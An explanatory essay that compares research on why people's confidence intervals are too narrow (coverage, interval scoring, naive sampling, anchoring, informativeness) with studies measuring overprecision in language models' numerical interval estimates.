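# Can debiasing techniques for human interval judgment fix overprecision in language models?

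## Confidence intervals, coverage and what counts as a fix

In the psychology of judgment, a confidence interval is a range that someone gives for an unknown number, such as a repair bill, along with how likely they think the range is to contain it. Statisticians use the term differently, for a range they compute from a sample of data. Since at least 1969, psychologists have found that people make their ranges too narrow, so that their 90% intervals miss the true number far more than 10% of the time. Language models do the same. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs are Overconfident* that models' 99% intervals contained the truth only about 65% of the time. Psychologists have tried several remedies on people, and some may also work on models.

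The task is easy to try. For each of these quantities, write down a low number and a high number, so that you are 90% sure the true value lies between them:

- the year in which Microsoft released the first version of Windows
- the number of personal computers that manufacturers shipped worldwide in 2001
- IBM's total revenue in 2001
- the share of Americans who used online banking in January 2001
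- the share of the world's search-engine users who used Google in September 2002

The answers are 1985, 134 million, $85.87 billion, 5% and 55.1%. The questions come from *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). Someone whose 90% intervals contained the true answer 90% of the time would miss two or more of the five only about 8% of the time.

The 90% here is the *stated level*, the confidence the judge claims for the interval. *Coverage* is the share of intervals that contain the true value; psychologists usually call it the hit rate. It applies only to a batch of intervals, since a single interval either contains the true value or doesn't. A *fractile* is a value below which a person or model places a given share of probability. If you think there is a 5% chance that IBM took in less than $20 billion, then $20 billion is your 5th fractile, and your 90%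 interval runs from there to your 95th fractile, leaving a 5% chance on each side. *Overprecision* is excessive certainty about a quantity, and it shows up as coverage below the stated level.

In *interval production*, the judge names an interval for a given confidence level. In *interval evaluation*, the judge receives an interval and says how likely it is to contain the true value. Logically these are the same question, but people do not answer them consistently.

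*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that researchers had studied under one name. A student who thinks she got five quiz questions right when she got three has overestimated her performance. If she thinks she came top when half the class beat her, she has overplaced herself relative to others. Overprecision is being too sure of a belief, whether or not the belief is flattering. Suppose a hundred students are each 90% sure that they scored below 5 out of 10, and twenty of them scored above 5. The students expected low scores but were still too sure, because at 90% confidence only about ten of them should have been wrong.

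The three also behave differently. On hard tasks people overestimate their scores but rank themselves too low against others, and on easy tasks both errors reverse. Overprecision does not reverse this way. Moore and Healy noted that some ways of asking produce less of it, but none they reviewed produced underprecision. So teaching people to be modest would not obviously widen their intervals.

### How often people's intervals contain the truth

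In the research that McKenzie and colleagues reviewed, people's 90% intervals typically contained the truth 30% to 60% of the time. Obscure questions might explain this, since experimenters often ask undergraduates about things such as the gestation period of an Asian elephant. People who know a subject might do better.

To find out, the three psychologists gave 40 questions to 43 information-technology professionals and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Half the questions were about the university and half about the IT industry, so each group were experts on one half and novices on the other. They told everyone to expect about four misses in 40. On questions whose answer was a percentage, coverage was 44% for experts and 41% for novices. On questions about quantities, it was 43% for experts and 36% for novices.

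The percentage questions show why knowledge improved coverage so little. Experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth, which raises coverage, but they were also narrower, which lowers it, and the two effects roughly cancelled. A separate group of 136 students, asked to predict the results on these questions, did not anticipate this and expected the experts' coverage to be about 75%.

The experts were still useful. A narrower range around a better guess is worth having even if its 90% label is false, but coverage does not measure this improvement.

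### Why coverage is a poor goal, and a better one

Anyone can reach 90% coverage without giving useful answers, for example by answering "between zero and a billion" nine times out of ten and writing nonsense the tenth time. Yaniv and Foster (1997) report in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation* that students in classroom demonstrations have pointed out much the same trick.

McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $500,000. One person had estimated $480,000 to $520,000, and another $200,000 to $800,000. Both intervals contain the price, but only the narrower one helps a buyer decide what to bid. If the house had sold for $525,000, many people would still prefer the narrower interval, even though it would not contain the price.

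What is needed is a measure that charges for width as well as for misses. The *interval score*, also known as the Winkler score, does this:

score = width + (2/α) × distance of the miss

Here α is the chance of a miss that the stated level allows, so 0.10 for a 90% interval, and the distance is zero if the interval contains the truth. Lower scores are better. At 90%, the multiplier 2/α is 20, so each unit by which the interval misses the truth adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. Suppose the truth is 26. The interval from 10 to 20 has a width of 10 and misses by 6, so it scores 10 + 20 × 6 = 130. The interval from 5 to 30 contains the truth, so it scores its width, 25. If the truth were 15, both intervals would contain it, and the narrow one would score 10 to the wide one's 25.

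For the house that sold at $525,000, the narrow estimate scores 40,000 + 20 × 5,000 = 140,000 and the wide one scores 600,000. This ranking matches the common preference. The price would have to reach $548,000 for the two scores to be equal.

The multiplier is set so that a judge gets the best expected score by reporting an honest 90% interval. Suppose a judge considers raising the upper bound by one unit. This adds one penalty point for certain and removes 20 if the truth lies above the new bound. Raising the bound therefore improves the expected score as long as the judge thinks the chance of that is more than 1 in 20, so the best upper bound is the 95th percentile of the judge's beliefs. The same reasoning puts the lower bound at the 5th. Statisticians call a score with this property *proper*. Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020) write in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*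 that forecasters under such a score have no incentive to report anything but their true belief.

Coverage and score can also rank models differently on real data. Bracher and colleagues compared two statistical models that forecast flu activity in the United States a week ahead during the 2016–17 season. One model's 80% intervals had 88% coverage and the other's had 100%, so the first model's coverage was closer to the stated level. But the second had the better score, 0.25 against 0.35, on a version of the measure that averages over many stated levels. The widths were similar, but the first model received larger penalties for its misses.

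The score is in the units of the question, so in a quiz that mixes dates with company revenues, the revenue questions will dominate the total. Researchers have to put the answers on a common scale first. Epstein and colleagues did this by asking only for the power of ten.

### Three meanings of "fix"

When someone claims that a technique fixes overprecision, the claim can mean at least three things.

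The weakest kind of fix makes intervals reach their stated level, so that 90% intervals now contain the truth 90% of the time. As the billion-wide answers show, such a fix may be useless.

A stronger claim is that the technique improves the intervals' scores more than *uniform widening* would have. Uniform widening stretches every interval by the same rule, for instance by doubling each one around its midpoint. It requires no insight into the particular question, only a record of the judge's past errors. Conformal prediction is a refined version of this, a statistical method that calculates the amount of widening from past errors. Yaniv and Foster calculated that the median participant in one of their studies would have had to widen 95% intervals by a factor of 17 for them to contain the true answer 95% of the time. Widening an estimate of 200 to 260 million for the population of the United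 States by that factor would give a range from minus 280 million to 740 million.

To beat this baseline, a technique has to widen the intervals that most need it. Suppose a judge answers one question with 90 to 110, where the truth is 105, and another with 40 to 60, where the truth is 90. Stretching both intervals fourfold, to 60 to 140 and 10 to 90, just captures both answers and gives an average score of 80. A technique that helped the judge see how uncertain the second answer was, and widen only that interval to 10 to 90, would give an average score of 50. Coverage is 100% in both cases. There seems to be little reason to use a debiasing technique that does no better than the stretch, at least where past errors are on record.

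The most demanding claim about a debiasing technique is that it makes the judge's belief less certain, and that this shows in bets or later decisions. Someone who obeys an instruction to double every interval may still act exactly as before. Mannes and Moore (2013), in *A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment*, tested for overprecision without asking for intervals. *People Are Overly Confident in Their Own Knowledge, Despite Errors*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a set-up in which participants estimated the local high temperature on randomly chosen days and earned lottery tickets for accuracy. Sometimes a near miss in either direction earned tickets. At other times the rules penalized errors in one direction more than errors in the other. A person who is unsure of the temperature should then move the estimate well away from the side with the larger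 penalty. Participants adjusted their estimates too little, given what they actually knew.

Which meaning matters depends on who uses the interval. McKenzie and colleagues retell how an American manufacturer asked its marketing staff for a range of likely sales in order to plan a new factory. The range was too narrow, and the factory could not meet demand. An analyst at headquarters could have prevented this by widening the range, without changing what the marketing staff believed. But if the marketing staff had been planning the factory themselves, using their own sense of what was likely, correcting the range on paper would have helped little.

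### How a language model produces an interval

A language model writes its answer piece by piece. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next piece, which may be a word, part of a word or a few digits. The software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model produces an interval such as "between 5,000 and 8,000" in the same way. The lower bound usually comes first, so the model generates the upper bound from text that already includes the lower one and any earlier working. Because the pieces are picked at random, asking the same question again can produce a different interval. This procedure does not guarantee that the two bounds are the 5th and 95th fractiles of any probability distribution.

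One can also get an interval from a model by asking for a single best answer many times and taking the fractiles of the replies. Some interfaces also reveal *log-probabilities*, the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to each possible next piece of text. Epstein and colleagues asked a model to reply with a whole number only, read off the probabilities of the likeliest replies, and collected numbers from the most probable downwards until their combined probability passed the stated level. The resulting interval can differ from the one the model writes when asked directly. *Post-training*, the training that a model receives after it has learned to predict text, shapes it into an assistant, often by rewarding the answers that people prefer. This training also alters the probabilities from which all these intervals come. A narrow interval could therefore come from what the model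 has learned about the quantity or from what it has learned about how to answer.

### Does low coverage show that people are irrational?

A similar doubt applies to people. Perhaps the interval that a person states was never a report of what they believe with 90% confidence.

In *Good Guesses*, the philosophers Dorst and Mandelkern (2021) propose a theory that leads to this conclusion. They imagine a student, Latif, who will choose between four law schools, with a 38% chance of Yale, 30% of Harvard, 20% of Stanford and 12% of NYU. "Yale" is a natural guess about where he will go and "not Yale" is a strange one, even though "not Yale" is more likely to be true. They argue that people who guess are trading accuracy against informativeness, because they want to say something true that also rules out alternatives.

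The same reasoning makes overprecision in intervals look less like a failing. A narrow interval rules out more values than a wide one. If people treat a request for a 90% interval as they treat most everyday questions, they will give up some accuracy to be useful, and their coverage will fall below 90% even if their underlying probabilities are sound. In that case, they have misread an unusual request and may not be overestimating what they know.

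Some evidence fits this account. According to McKenzie and colleagues, when researchers ask people afterwards how many of their intervals contained the truth, their estimates are consistently below the stated level, so people do not seem to believe that their 90% intervals are right 90% of the time. In *Overconfident for real?*, Krawczyk (2011) paid participants under a rule that rewarded honest bounds the most, and they gave wider intervals with higher coverage than a control group. Payment had a stronger effect than feedback or an explicit warning. This fits the idea that money made participants give accuracy more weight, though Krawczyk's interpretation is that unpaid participants don't think hard enough.

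But the same after-the-fact estimates also count against the theory as a full explanation, because they are still higher than the actual coverage. When people are only counting hits, the informativeness of a narrow interval no longer matters, yet they still overestimate how many hits they have.

In *Overconfidence in Probability Distributions*, Soll, Palley and colleagues (2023) measured overprecision without asking for intervals. They asked 594 people online about things like the commuting time of a random worker in Philadelphia. Participants used sliders to assign probabilities to ranges that together covered every possible answer, so they didn't have to choose how narrow an interval to give. They knew that honest settings would maximize their expected bonus, but their confidence still exceeded their accuracy by about 10 percentage points on average. The bonuses were only about 55 cents,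 so some participants may not have tried their hardest. Mannes and Moore's temperature experiments also suggest that overprecision isn't just an attempt to be informative, since people shaded their estimates too little towards safety, and doing so doesn't make an estimate more informative.

Ten points is much less than the 30 to 60 by which ordinary 90% intervals fall short. The tasks and questions differ, so one figure cannot simply be subtracted from the other. Still, it seems likely that a fair part of the shortfall in interval production comes from how people understand and answer the request, and a smaller part from misplaced certainty. A change of wording might remove the first part without changing any belief, but it would probably not reduce the misplaced certainty.

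## Why people's intervals are too narrow

Psychologists have proposed at least six causes of narrow intervals, and the right remedy depends on which of them are correct. An imaginary case from the 1970s helps to tell them apart. Someone has to give a 98% interval for the number of foreign cars that the United States imported in 1968. The person assumes that there were about 180 million Americans and one car for every three of them, which makes 60 million cars. If a car lasts about ten years, Americans bought 6 million new ones a year, or perhaps 9 million, since the number of cars was growing. The person assumes that foreign makes had about 10% of the market and so estimates around 900,000 imports, then adds and subtracts a few hundred thousand and answers "600,000 to 1,200,000".

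*Overconfidence in Estimation* (Block and Harper, 1991) uses this case, taken from Slovic, Kunreuther and White, to illustrate one cause, anchoring on a best guess. But the reasoning could have gone wrong at several other points.

### One-sided search of memory

At each step the person thought of one plausible value and moved on. But cars might have lasted seven years or fourteen, and the foreign share might have been 5% or 20%. With 60 million cars on the road, those values give estimates from about 210,000 imports to 1.7 million.

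Once an answer comes to mind, people may generally search their memory for facts that support it, and what they find makes them feel more sure of the answer. The main evidence is that Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had some success with a remedy that targets this habit, which was to ask people why their answer might be wrong.

A one-sided search would also explain why warnings help so little. Block and Harper asked 100 psychology students for 50% intervals, and half of the students first read a notice in capital letters that people are usually too confident about such estimates. On unfamiliar quantities, such as the area of Singapore, coverage was 29% without the warning and 38% with it. The warning gave students reason to think they were probably missing something, but no help in finding it.

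However, one-sided search should produce at least as much overconfidence in two-choice questions as in intervals. Someone who has picked one of two answers has a position to defend, while someone giving an interval has to consider both how high and how low the number could be. Soll and Klayman's *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates* (2004) found that two-choice questions produce much less overconfidence. So one-sided search may contribute to narrow intervals, but it doesn't explain why intervals produce more overconfidence than other ways of asking.

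### Taking a small sample for the whole

People could search their memories fairly and still give narrow intervals because they recall so few cases. Juslin, Winman and Hansson (2007) set out this explanation, the *naive sampling model*, in *The naïve intuitive statistician*. They had explained the mechanism earlier in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003), using a question about the population of Burma.

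Suppose you don't know Burma's population. You know that Burma is in Asia, so you think of other Asian countries whose populations you know, perhaps four of them. For an interval you are certain of, you use the range from the smallest of the four populations to the largest. For a 50% interval, you use the range that holds the middle half. Your only "naive" step is to treat the spread of these four populations as the spread for all Asian countries.

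How often will the widest of these intervals, from smallest to largest, contain the truth? Line up Burma and the four recalled countries in order of population. If all five are random draws from the same group, Burma is equally likely to be in any of the five places. It lies outside your interval only if it is first or last, and the chance of that is 2 in 5. So coverage is 60%, although you felt certain. With n recalled cases, the chance that a new one falls between the lowest and the highest is

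(n − 1) / (n + 1)

which is 50% for three cases and 75% for seven. You would have to recall 19 countries to reach 90%.

Small samples cause two errors. They usually miss the extremes, so their spread is too small, and their middle is usually some way from the true middle. For 50% intervals based on four cases, Hansson and colleagues calculated that the first error alone would reduce coverage to 39%, and both together to 34%. They also simulated the process with the populations of 188 countries, drawing the comparison cases from the same continent as the target. With three cases, half of the supposedly certain intervals contained the true population, as the formula implies.

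The model is attractive because it produces coverage close to what experimenters find without assuming any bias in memory or wish to impress anyone. It also has some support from outside interval questions. In four experiments, Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) predicted people's best guesses better by assuming that people draw a few cases when asked, as many as short-term memory can hold, than by assuming that they consult a stored picture of the whole distribution. Participants sometimes even guessed values that they demonstrably knew to be the least likely.

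If short-term memory limits how many comparisons people can recall, experts should recall better comparisons than novices but not many more. That would fit what McKenzie and colleagues found when they tested information-technology professionals and students. The professionals' intervals were better centered, but they contained the true value only slightly more often.

But nobody can observe how many cases a person recalls, so researchers have some freedom to choose the number that fits. People also don't always estimate from comparable cases. The person in the car example recalled no other import figures and instead multiplied a few rough numbers together.

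If small samples are the main problem, having people list more cases or showing them real data should help. Switching from interval production to interval evaluation should help too. The range of a small sample is too narrow, but the share of the sample that falls inside a given range is a nearly unbiased estimate of the true share. So the same four countries that lead to too narrow a range in interval production should lead to a fairly good estimate in interval evaluation.

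### Anchoring on a best guess

Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1974 that people start from an initial value, the *anchor*, and adjust away from it too little. In their best-known demonstration, they spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

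They thought the same process made intervals too narrow. A person asked for a high and a low value first thinks of a best guess, such as 900,000 cars, and then doesn't move far enough from it in either direction. They supported this with a second demonstration. One group named 10th and 90th fractiles, and Block and Harper calculated that the resulting 80% intervals contained the true value 52% of the time. Another group was given values and judged the odds that each one exceeded the truth. This group's answers were too cautious, as if people had started from even odds and not moved far enough.

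The idea that people anchor on a best guess soon became the textbook explanation. If people already do this in their heads, making them write the guess down should leave their intervals unchanged or make them even narrower. Block and Harper were the first to test this directly.

In an experiment with 120 people, writing down a best guess before choosing an interval improved coverage. Everyone gave 90% intervals for ten unfamiliar quantities. A third of them just gave the intervals, and their coverage was about 35%. Another third had to think of a best guess and keep it in mind while choosing the bounds, which made no difference. The rest wrote down their best guess first, and their coverage was 44%.

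In a further experiment, some participants received a best guess written by someone else. The borrowed guess acted as an anchor, pulling the middle of their intervals towards it, but their coverage was about the same as that of people with no written guess. Block and Harper also asked some participants in each group to rate, from 1 to 10, how well they could estimate each quantity. The average rating was 5.1 among those with a borrowed guess, 4.3 among those with none, and 3.5 among those who had written their own. Block and Harper suggest that having to commit to a number makes people notice how little they know.

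It is not certain that writing a best guess first helps. Yaniv and Foster asked students for a best guess followed by a "plus-or-minus error", and 45% of the resulting intervals contained the truth. The figure was 43% for another group, who gave 95% intervals without writing a guess first, and the difference was not significant. The comparison is imperfect because the plus-or-minus group had no stated confidence level to aim for. The gain that Block and Harper found in 90% intervals came from wider intervals, not better guesses, and they did not test whether widening all intervals uniformly would have worked as well.

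Anchors affect where people put their intervals, but there is little evidence that they make the intervals narrow. If they did, the remedy would be to keep people from forming a best guess, or to have them start from the extremes and work inwards. Block and Harper's results favor nearly the opposite approach.

### Preferring an informative answer

Dorst and Mandelkern's theory of guessing, in which people give up some accuracy to be useful, builds on earlier experiments about what listeners want. In *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (Yaniv and Foster, 1995), participants compared two estimates of how many countries belonged to the United Nations in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". They knew that the true number was 159, which only the second estimate contained, but 90% of them preferred the first.

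As with the house prices, the narrow estimate that participants preferred has the lower, and so better, interval score at 90%, with 10 + 20 × 9 = 190 against 250 for the wide one. If these were 95% intervals, the penalty for a miss would double, and the wide estimate would score better, with 250 against 370. The participants did not know of any stated confidence level, and their choice was reasonable without one.

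People who are given a confidence level largely ignore it, and many seem to respond with the kind of range they would give in conversation. In their 1997 studies, Yaniv and Foster put the same 42 questions to different groups of people. One group answered as if a friend had asked them in casual conversation, as precisely as they felt comfortable. Another group had to give 95% intervals. The typical widths were 11.4 and 13.2, which is not a significant difference. Block and Harper similarly found that, without a written guess, coverage on unfamiliar quantities was about 35% whether they asked for 50% or 90% intervals.

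Yaniv and Foster suggest that conversation favors narrow ranges because listeners can tell at once whether an estimate is informative but may not find out until much later whether it was right. The reward for precision therefore comes sooner than the penalty for error. This preference for narrow ranges seems to be strongest when people know little. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers. Those with little knowledge could not be both confident and informative, and they often chose to be informative. People could avoid this conflict by answering "don't know" when that option was available.

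In *Confidence interval estimation tasks and the economics of overconfidence*, Cesarini, Sandewall and Johannesson (2006) tried to measure how much of the problem comes from this reluctance to give wide ranges. They used payment and asked participants how many of their intervals they thought were right. Together these changes reduced measured overconfidence by about 65%. They concluded that people have a deep aversion to wide intervals and attributed it to a socially sensible trade-off between informativeness and accuracy.

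That figure should be read with care, because the first change affects how overconfidence is measured, not the intervals themselves. Suppose someone gives ten 90% intervals, of which four contain the truth, and afterwards guesses that six do. Their overconfidence is 50 percentage points measured against the stated 90%, but only 20 measured against their own guess. The second result is 60% smaller, but the intervals are the same, so anyone who relies on them is no better off.

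There is also some doubt about whether listeners dislike uncertainty. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) ran studies in which participants chose between their own forecast and an advisor's. In all but one, participants tended to choose the advisor's more often when it came with a confidence interval. But these studies compared an interval with a single number, not a wide interval with a narrow one. Speakers may also be wrong about what their listeners want.

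In the discussion under Dorst and Mandelkern's essay *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, a reader asked why people would keep to a conversational habit when an experimenter has asked for something else. One of the two authors compared the habit to reading. Reading is automatic and nearly always useful, so many people who see the word "red" printed in black ink say "red" when asked to name the color of the ink. The author added that paying people properly for honest intervals ought to make a difference, but did not know of any study that had done it. In Krawczyk's experiment, such payment widened intervals and raised coverage.

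If the theory is right and people give much the same range whatever the stated level, their 20% intervals should contain the truth *more* than 20% of the time. The same author had heard second-hand of unpublished results like this. Published results would be good evidence for the theory, since most of the other causes would make intervals too narrow at every level.

If people's intervals are too narrow mainly because people are trying to be informative, the remedies should be to pay them, let them answer "don't know", or ask a question that a narrow range wouldn't answer more informatively. One example is "How likely is it that the population is above 60 million?", because "95%" is no more informative than "50%".

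### Random error in placing the bounds

Intervals can have low coverage even if people have no bias towards narrow ones. Soll and Klayman give the example of someone unsure of a date, whose belief follows a bell curve centered on 1820 with a standard deviation of 15.6 years. The correct 80% interval then runs from 1800 to 1840, but people don't know their own beliefs that exactly. Suppose this person places both bounds five years too close to 1820 half the time, and five years too far from it the other half.

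| Interval | Chance of containing the truth |
|---|---|
| 1805 to 1835 | 66% |
| 1800 to 1840 | 80% |
| 1795 to 1845 | 89% |

The narrow error lowers coverage by 14 percentage points and the wide one raises it by only 9, so average coverage falls to about 78%. The loss is larger because a bell curve is higher near the middle, so the five years removed just inside a bound are more probable than the five years added just outside it. Sliding the whole interval five years earlier or later also reduces coverage to about 78%.

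Nobody places bounds perfectly, so random error certainly lowers coverage to some extent, but it cannot explain much of the shortfall. If a person's errors were equally large and equally frequent in both directions, the coverage of 90% intervals would fall to 50% only if half of them shrank to a single point while the other half doubled in width.

Soll and Klayman also concluded that variability in width contributed to overconfidence, but that the main cause was that people's intervals were systematically too narrow for what they knew. Some were only 40% as wide as they needed to be. On a bell curve, cutting a correct 90% interval to 40% of its width reduces coverage to 49%, which is well within the range psychologists usually find.

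Asking for an interval more than once and averaging the bounds reduces random error, because errors in opposite directions cancel, but it cannot correct an error that is the same every time.

### Knowing that one doesn't know, but not what to do about it

Alpert and Raiffa, who first documented low coverage in 1969, pleaded with their participants to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" and admit what they didn't know. This assumes that people don't notice their ignorance or won't admit it. Soll and colleagues have evidence that people may instead notice their ignorance but not know how it should affect their answer.

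They distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. If you pick a random worker in Atlanta, you can't be sure how long that person's commute is, because commutes vary. This *aleatory* uncertainty would remain even if you had the complete census figures. You probably don't have them, so you also have *epistemic* uncertainty about how commutes in Atlanta are distributed. A good probability judgment has to allow for both, so it should be more spread out than your best guess about the distribution.

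In these experiments, people did not spread their probabilities more widely when they knew less. In the slider experiment, some participants learned the true median for each question, such as the median household income in the city. This made their answers better centered, so they had good reason to be more confident than participants who didn't know the median. But the two groups spread their probabilities almost equally widely, and both spreads were close to that of the real distribution. In a second experiment, with 672 participants, the researchers told some people the most common category for the first three questions and then announced that they would stop doing so. Even after losing this information, people did not spread their probabilities more.

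The third experiment, with 960 people who had passed a short mathematics test, separated the two judgments. Commuting times, for example, were divided into five categories. One group estimated what percentage of workers fell into the most common category, whichever it was. The other group picked the category they thought was most common and then gave the chance that a random worker fell into it.

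The second number should be lower, because you may have picked the wrong category. Suppose you think the most common category holds 40% of workers and the other four hold 15% each, but you are only 60% sure which one is the most common. Then the chance that a random worker is in the category you picked is 0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 15% = 30%.

| | Average answer | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the most common category | 42% | 41% |
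| Chance of being in the chosen category | 41% | 28% |

People were nearly right about how closely values cluster in the world. Their mistake was to give almost the same number when they also had to allow for their own ignorance.

Soll and colleagues also asked half the participants in each group how confident they were of identifying the most common category. Asking this made no difference on average, but the results varied with confidence. Among people who said they were not at all confident, those who had picked a category gave it a probability about 14 percentage points lower than the first group gave the most common category. Among the extremely confident, they gave it a probability 15 points higher, which makes no sense, since the category you picked can't be likelier than the most common one. People seem to average their two kinds of uncertainty when they should add them, so when they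 feel sure of their pick, their answers make the world look more predictable than they believe it is.

This is good evidence about questions that involve a random draw. It is less clear how much it explains about quiz questions, such as the year of Mozart's birth, where all the uncertainty comes from what the person doesn't know. The participants also worked with probabilities in an unfamiliar format.

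If this is a main cause, reminding people that they may be wrong won't help, since they already know it. Doing the combining for them might help, by asking how spread out the values are, asking separately how far off their picture of the values might be, and calculating the interval from the two answers.

### Which of these can be true together

Most of these causes act at different stages of making an interval, so several can affect the same interval. Someone might recall four comparable cases, take their spread at face value, trim the range a little to sound helpful, and then place the bounds carelessly. Together these steps could make the interval much too narrow even if each had only a small effect. For example, if the sample alone would give 60% coverage and errors follow a bell curve, trimming a quarter off the width lowers coverage to about 47%.

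Some of the explanations conflict, at least in their strict forms. Juslin and colleagues assume people recall cases without bias, but the one-sided search explanation implies they don't. A sample can be both small and lopsided, but then the formula for n draws no longer holds exactly. The naive sampling model also fits poorly with the slider experiments. If people treated a handful of cases as the whole population, they should have believed that commutes and incomes vary much less than they do, but the participants' distributions were only slightly too concentrated.

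The naive sampling model and the preference for informative answers are harder to tell apart than they seem. In a study that Dorst and Mandelkern cite, people estimated that only about six in ten of their own 90% intervals were right. This seems to support the preference for informative answers, but a naive sampler might give the same estimate. Someone who bases an interval on four cases and later checks it against four new ones will find that, on average, about 60% of the new cases fall inside. That person would have been sincere in giving both the 90% interval and the later, lower estimate.

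The effect of the stated confidence level distinguishes the two explanations better. The middle half of a small sample is narrower than its full range, so a naive sampler should give much narrower intervals at 50% than at 90%. Block and Harper's participants had the same coverage at both levels, and the students in Yaniv and Foster's studies gave ranges of about the same width whether they were aiming for 95% or chatting to a friend. Small samples may well limit what people know when they begin to answer, but the width they state seems to depend more on what sounds like a normal range.

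## How often language models' intervals miss the truth

Language models' intervals also miss the truth too often, but how often depends heavily on the questions. In one test, the best model's 90% intervals contained the true answer 79% of the time, which is better than people usually do. In another, a weaker model's 95% intervals contained it less than 10% of the time.

Epstein and colleagues took their 500 test questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. Examples include how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10 trillion) and how many pounds of ants there are on Earth (about 100 billion). The prompt allowed brief reasoning and then required two whole numbers, the powers of ten at which the interval starts and ends. The 65% coverage they found for 99% intervals is an average over small, inexpensive models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

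GPT-4o-mini's misses were large on average. Its 90% intervals had an average interval score of 27.9, and each power of ten by which an interval misses adds 20 points. Even if the intervals were four powers of ten wide on average, their width would add only 4 points, leaving about 24 points per question from misses. Since 37% of the intervals missed, the average miss would be more than three powers of ten, or a factor of over a thousand, though a few enormous misses could account for much of that.

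Bahaj, Rahimi and colleagues (2025), in *Gauging Overprecision in LLMs*, asked GPT-4o-mini and the older GPT-3.5-turbo almost 7,000 questions with numerical answers. In the prompt, they explained what the interval's two bounds meant and told the model to make the interval wider the less sure it was. GPT-4o-mini's 95% intervals contained the right answer for 67% of academic and general-knowledge questions, 60% of medical questions and 21% of questions about company finances. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse, with 59%, 48% and 6%. The finance figures are probably unfair to both models, because those questions come from a collection that tests reasoning about companies' financial reports, and the prompt that Bahaj and colleagues describe doesn't include the reports.

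Stronger models can do worse if the questions are more obscure. Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, asked eleven models to estimate 400 statistics about personality, health and jobs, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely high in conscientiousness. They calculated the true values from raw data, so the models were unlikely to have seen them in print. The 95% intervals contained the true value 43% of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, 20% for GPT-5.2 and just under 10% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

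Models do better at forecasting the news. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, turned news articles into 1,000 questions about numbers that became known only after the models' training data ended. The models could search an archive of about 320,000 earlier articles before answering. None of the eleven models reached 90% coverage with its 90% intervals. Gemini 3.1 Pro had 79% coverage, GPT-5.4 had 75%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest, at 61.5%. Coverage was lowest for large numbers, with most models above 80% when the answer was between 1 and 10 but below 65% when it was above 100,000.

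Both of these tests included Claude Opus 4.5. Its 90% intervals for news forecasts contained the true value 65% to 73% of the time when it had background information but could not search, while its 95% intervals for population statistics did so only 43% of the time. A model's overprecision can therefore vary between sets of questions, so its coverage on one set is a poor guide to its coverage on another.

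### The stated level makes little difference

In Epstein and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini hardly widened its intervals when asked for a higher confidence level. Its intervals contained the true value 63% of the time when they asked for 90% intervals, 59% for 95% and 64% for 99%. Its average interval score almost exactly doubled between the 90% and 95% levels, from 27.9 to 55.6. The score's penalty for a miss also doubles between those levels, so this is roughly what would happen if the model had given the same intervals both times.

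Bahaj and colleagues tried five stated levels, starting as low as 60%. This was GPT-4o-mini's coverage:

| Questions | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company finances | 17% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 21% |
| Medical | 60% | 60% | 61% | 60% | 60% |
| General | 69% | 68% | 68% | 68% | 67% |
| General, with step-by-step reasoning | 81% | 81% | 81% | 80% | 80% |

On the general questions, the model's 60% and 95% intervals contained the truth about equally often, more than 60% of the time but less than 95%. Dorst and Mandelkern's theory of guessing predicts the same pattern in people.

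Some of this flatness is justified. One question is how many doses of an oral typhoid vaccine doctors recommend, and a model that can reliably answer three should give the same tight interval at every confidence level. But when a model can't reliably answer a question, its 95% interval should be much wider than its 60% interval, so coverage should still rise with the confidence level.

Bahaj and colleagues also found that the correlation between the stated level and the width of the interval was always within about 0.01 of zero. This is weaker evidence than the flat coverage. The answers range from single digits to trillions, so if the calculation used raw widths, a few huge intervals would have dominated the result.

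People are similarly unresponsive, as Block and Harper and Yaniv and Foster found.

Newer models do respond to the stated level, though not enough. Qin and Andriushchenko asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for 80%, 90% and 95% intervals. All three gave wider intervals at higher levels, but coverage fell further behind the stated level as that level rose. In another comparison, asking for 90% intervals instead of stating no level raised coverage by only about seven points, from 68% to 75% for GPT-5.4 and from 67% to 74% for Claude Opus 4.6. Both models' interval scores were also much better with the 90% instruction, so the extra width was worth having.

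### Whether width reflects what the model knows

A model's intervals could stay the same width whatever the stated confidence level, yet still be wider on questions it answers less accurately. If those intervals are all a third as wide as they should be, tripling every width would fix them. But if width is unrelated to accuracy, widening every interval enough for the hard questions would make the intervals on easy questions uselessly wide.

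Bahaj and colleagues found some evidence for the more hopeful case. The models' intervals, relative to the size of the numbers involved, were widest on the finance questions, narrower on the medical ones and narrowest on the general ones, which matches the order of difficulty. The researchers concluded that the models are aware at some level of how hard a task is but can't adjust their confidence when told to. However, this compares whole sets of questions, so it doesn't show that a model can distinguish a hard medical question from an easy one.

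Qin and Andriushchenko found that, within a single set of questions, every model gave wider intervals where its estimates were further off. They divided both the width and the error by the true value so that they could compare questions whose answers differed in size. This division can itself create a relationship between width and error, because both ratios come out large whenever the true value is much smaller than the model expected.

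They also found that coverage was lower when models searched more, at about 86% with one search and 65% with five. Models presumably searched more when questions were harder. If the intervals had widened in proportion to the difficulty, coverage would have stayed level.

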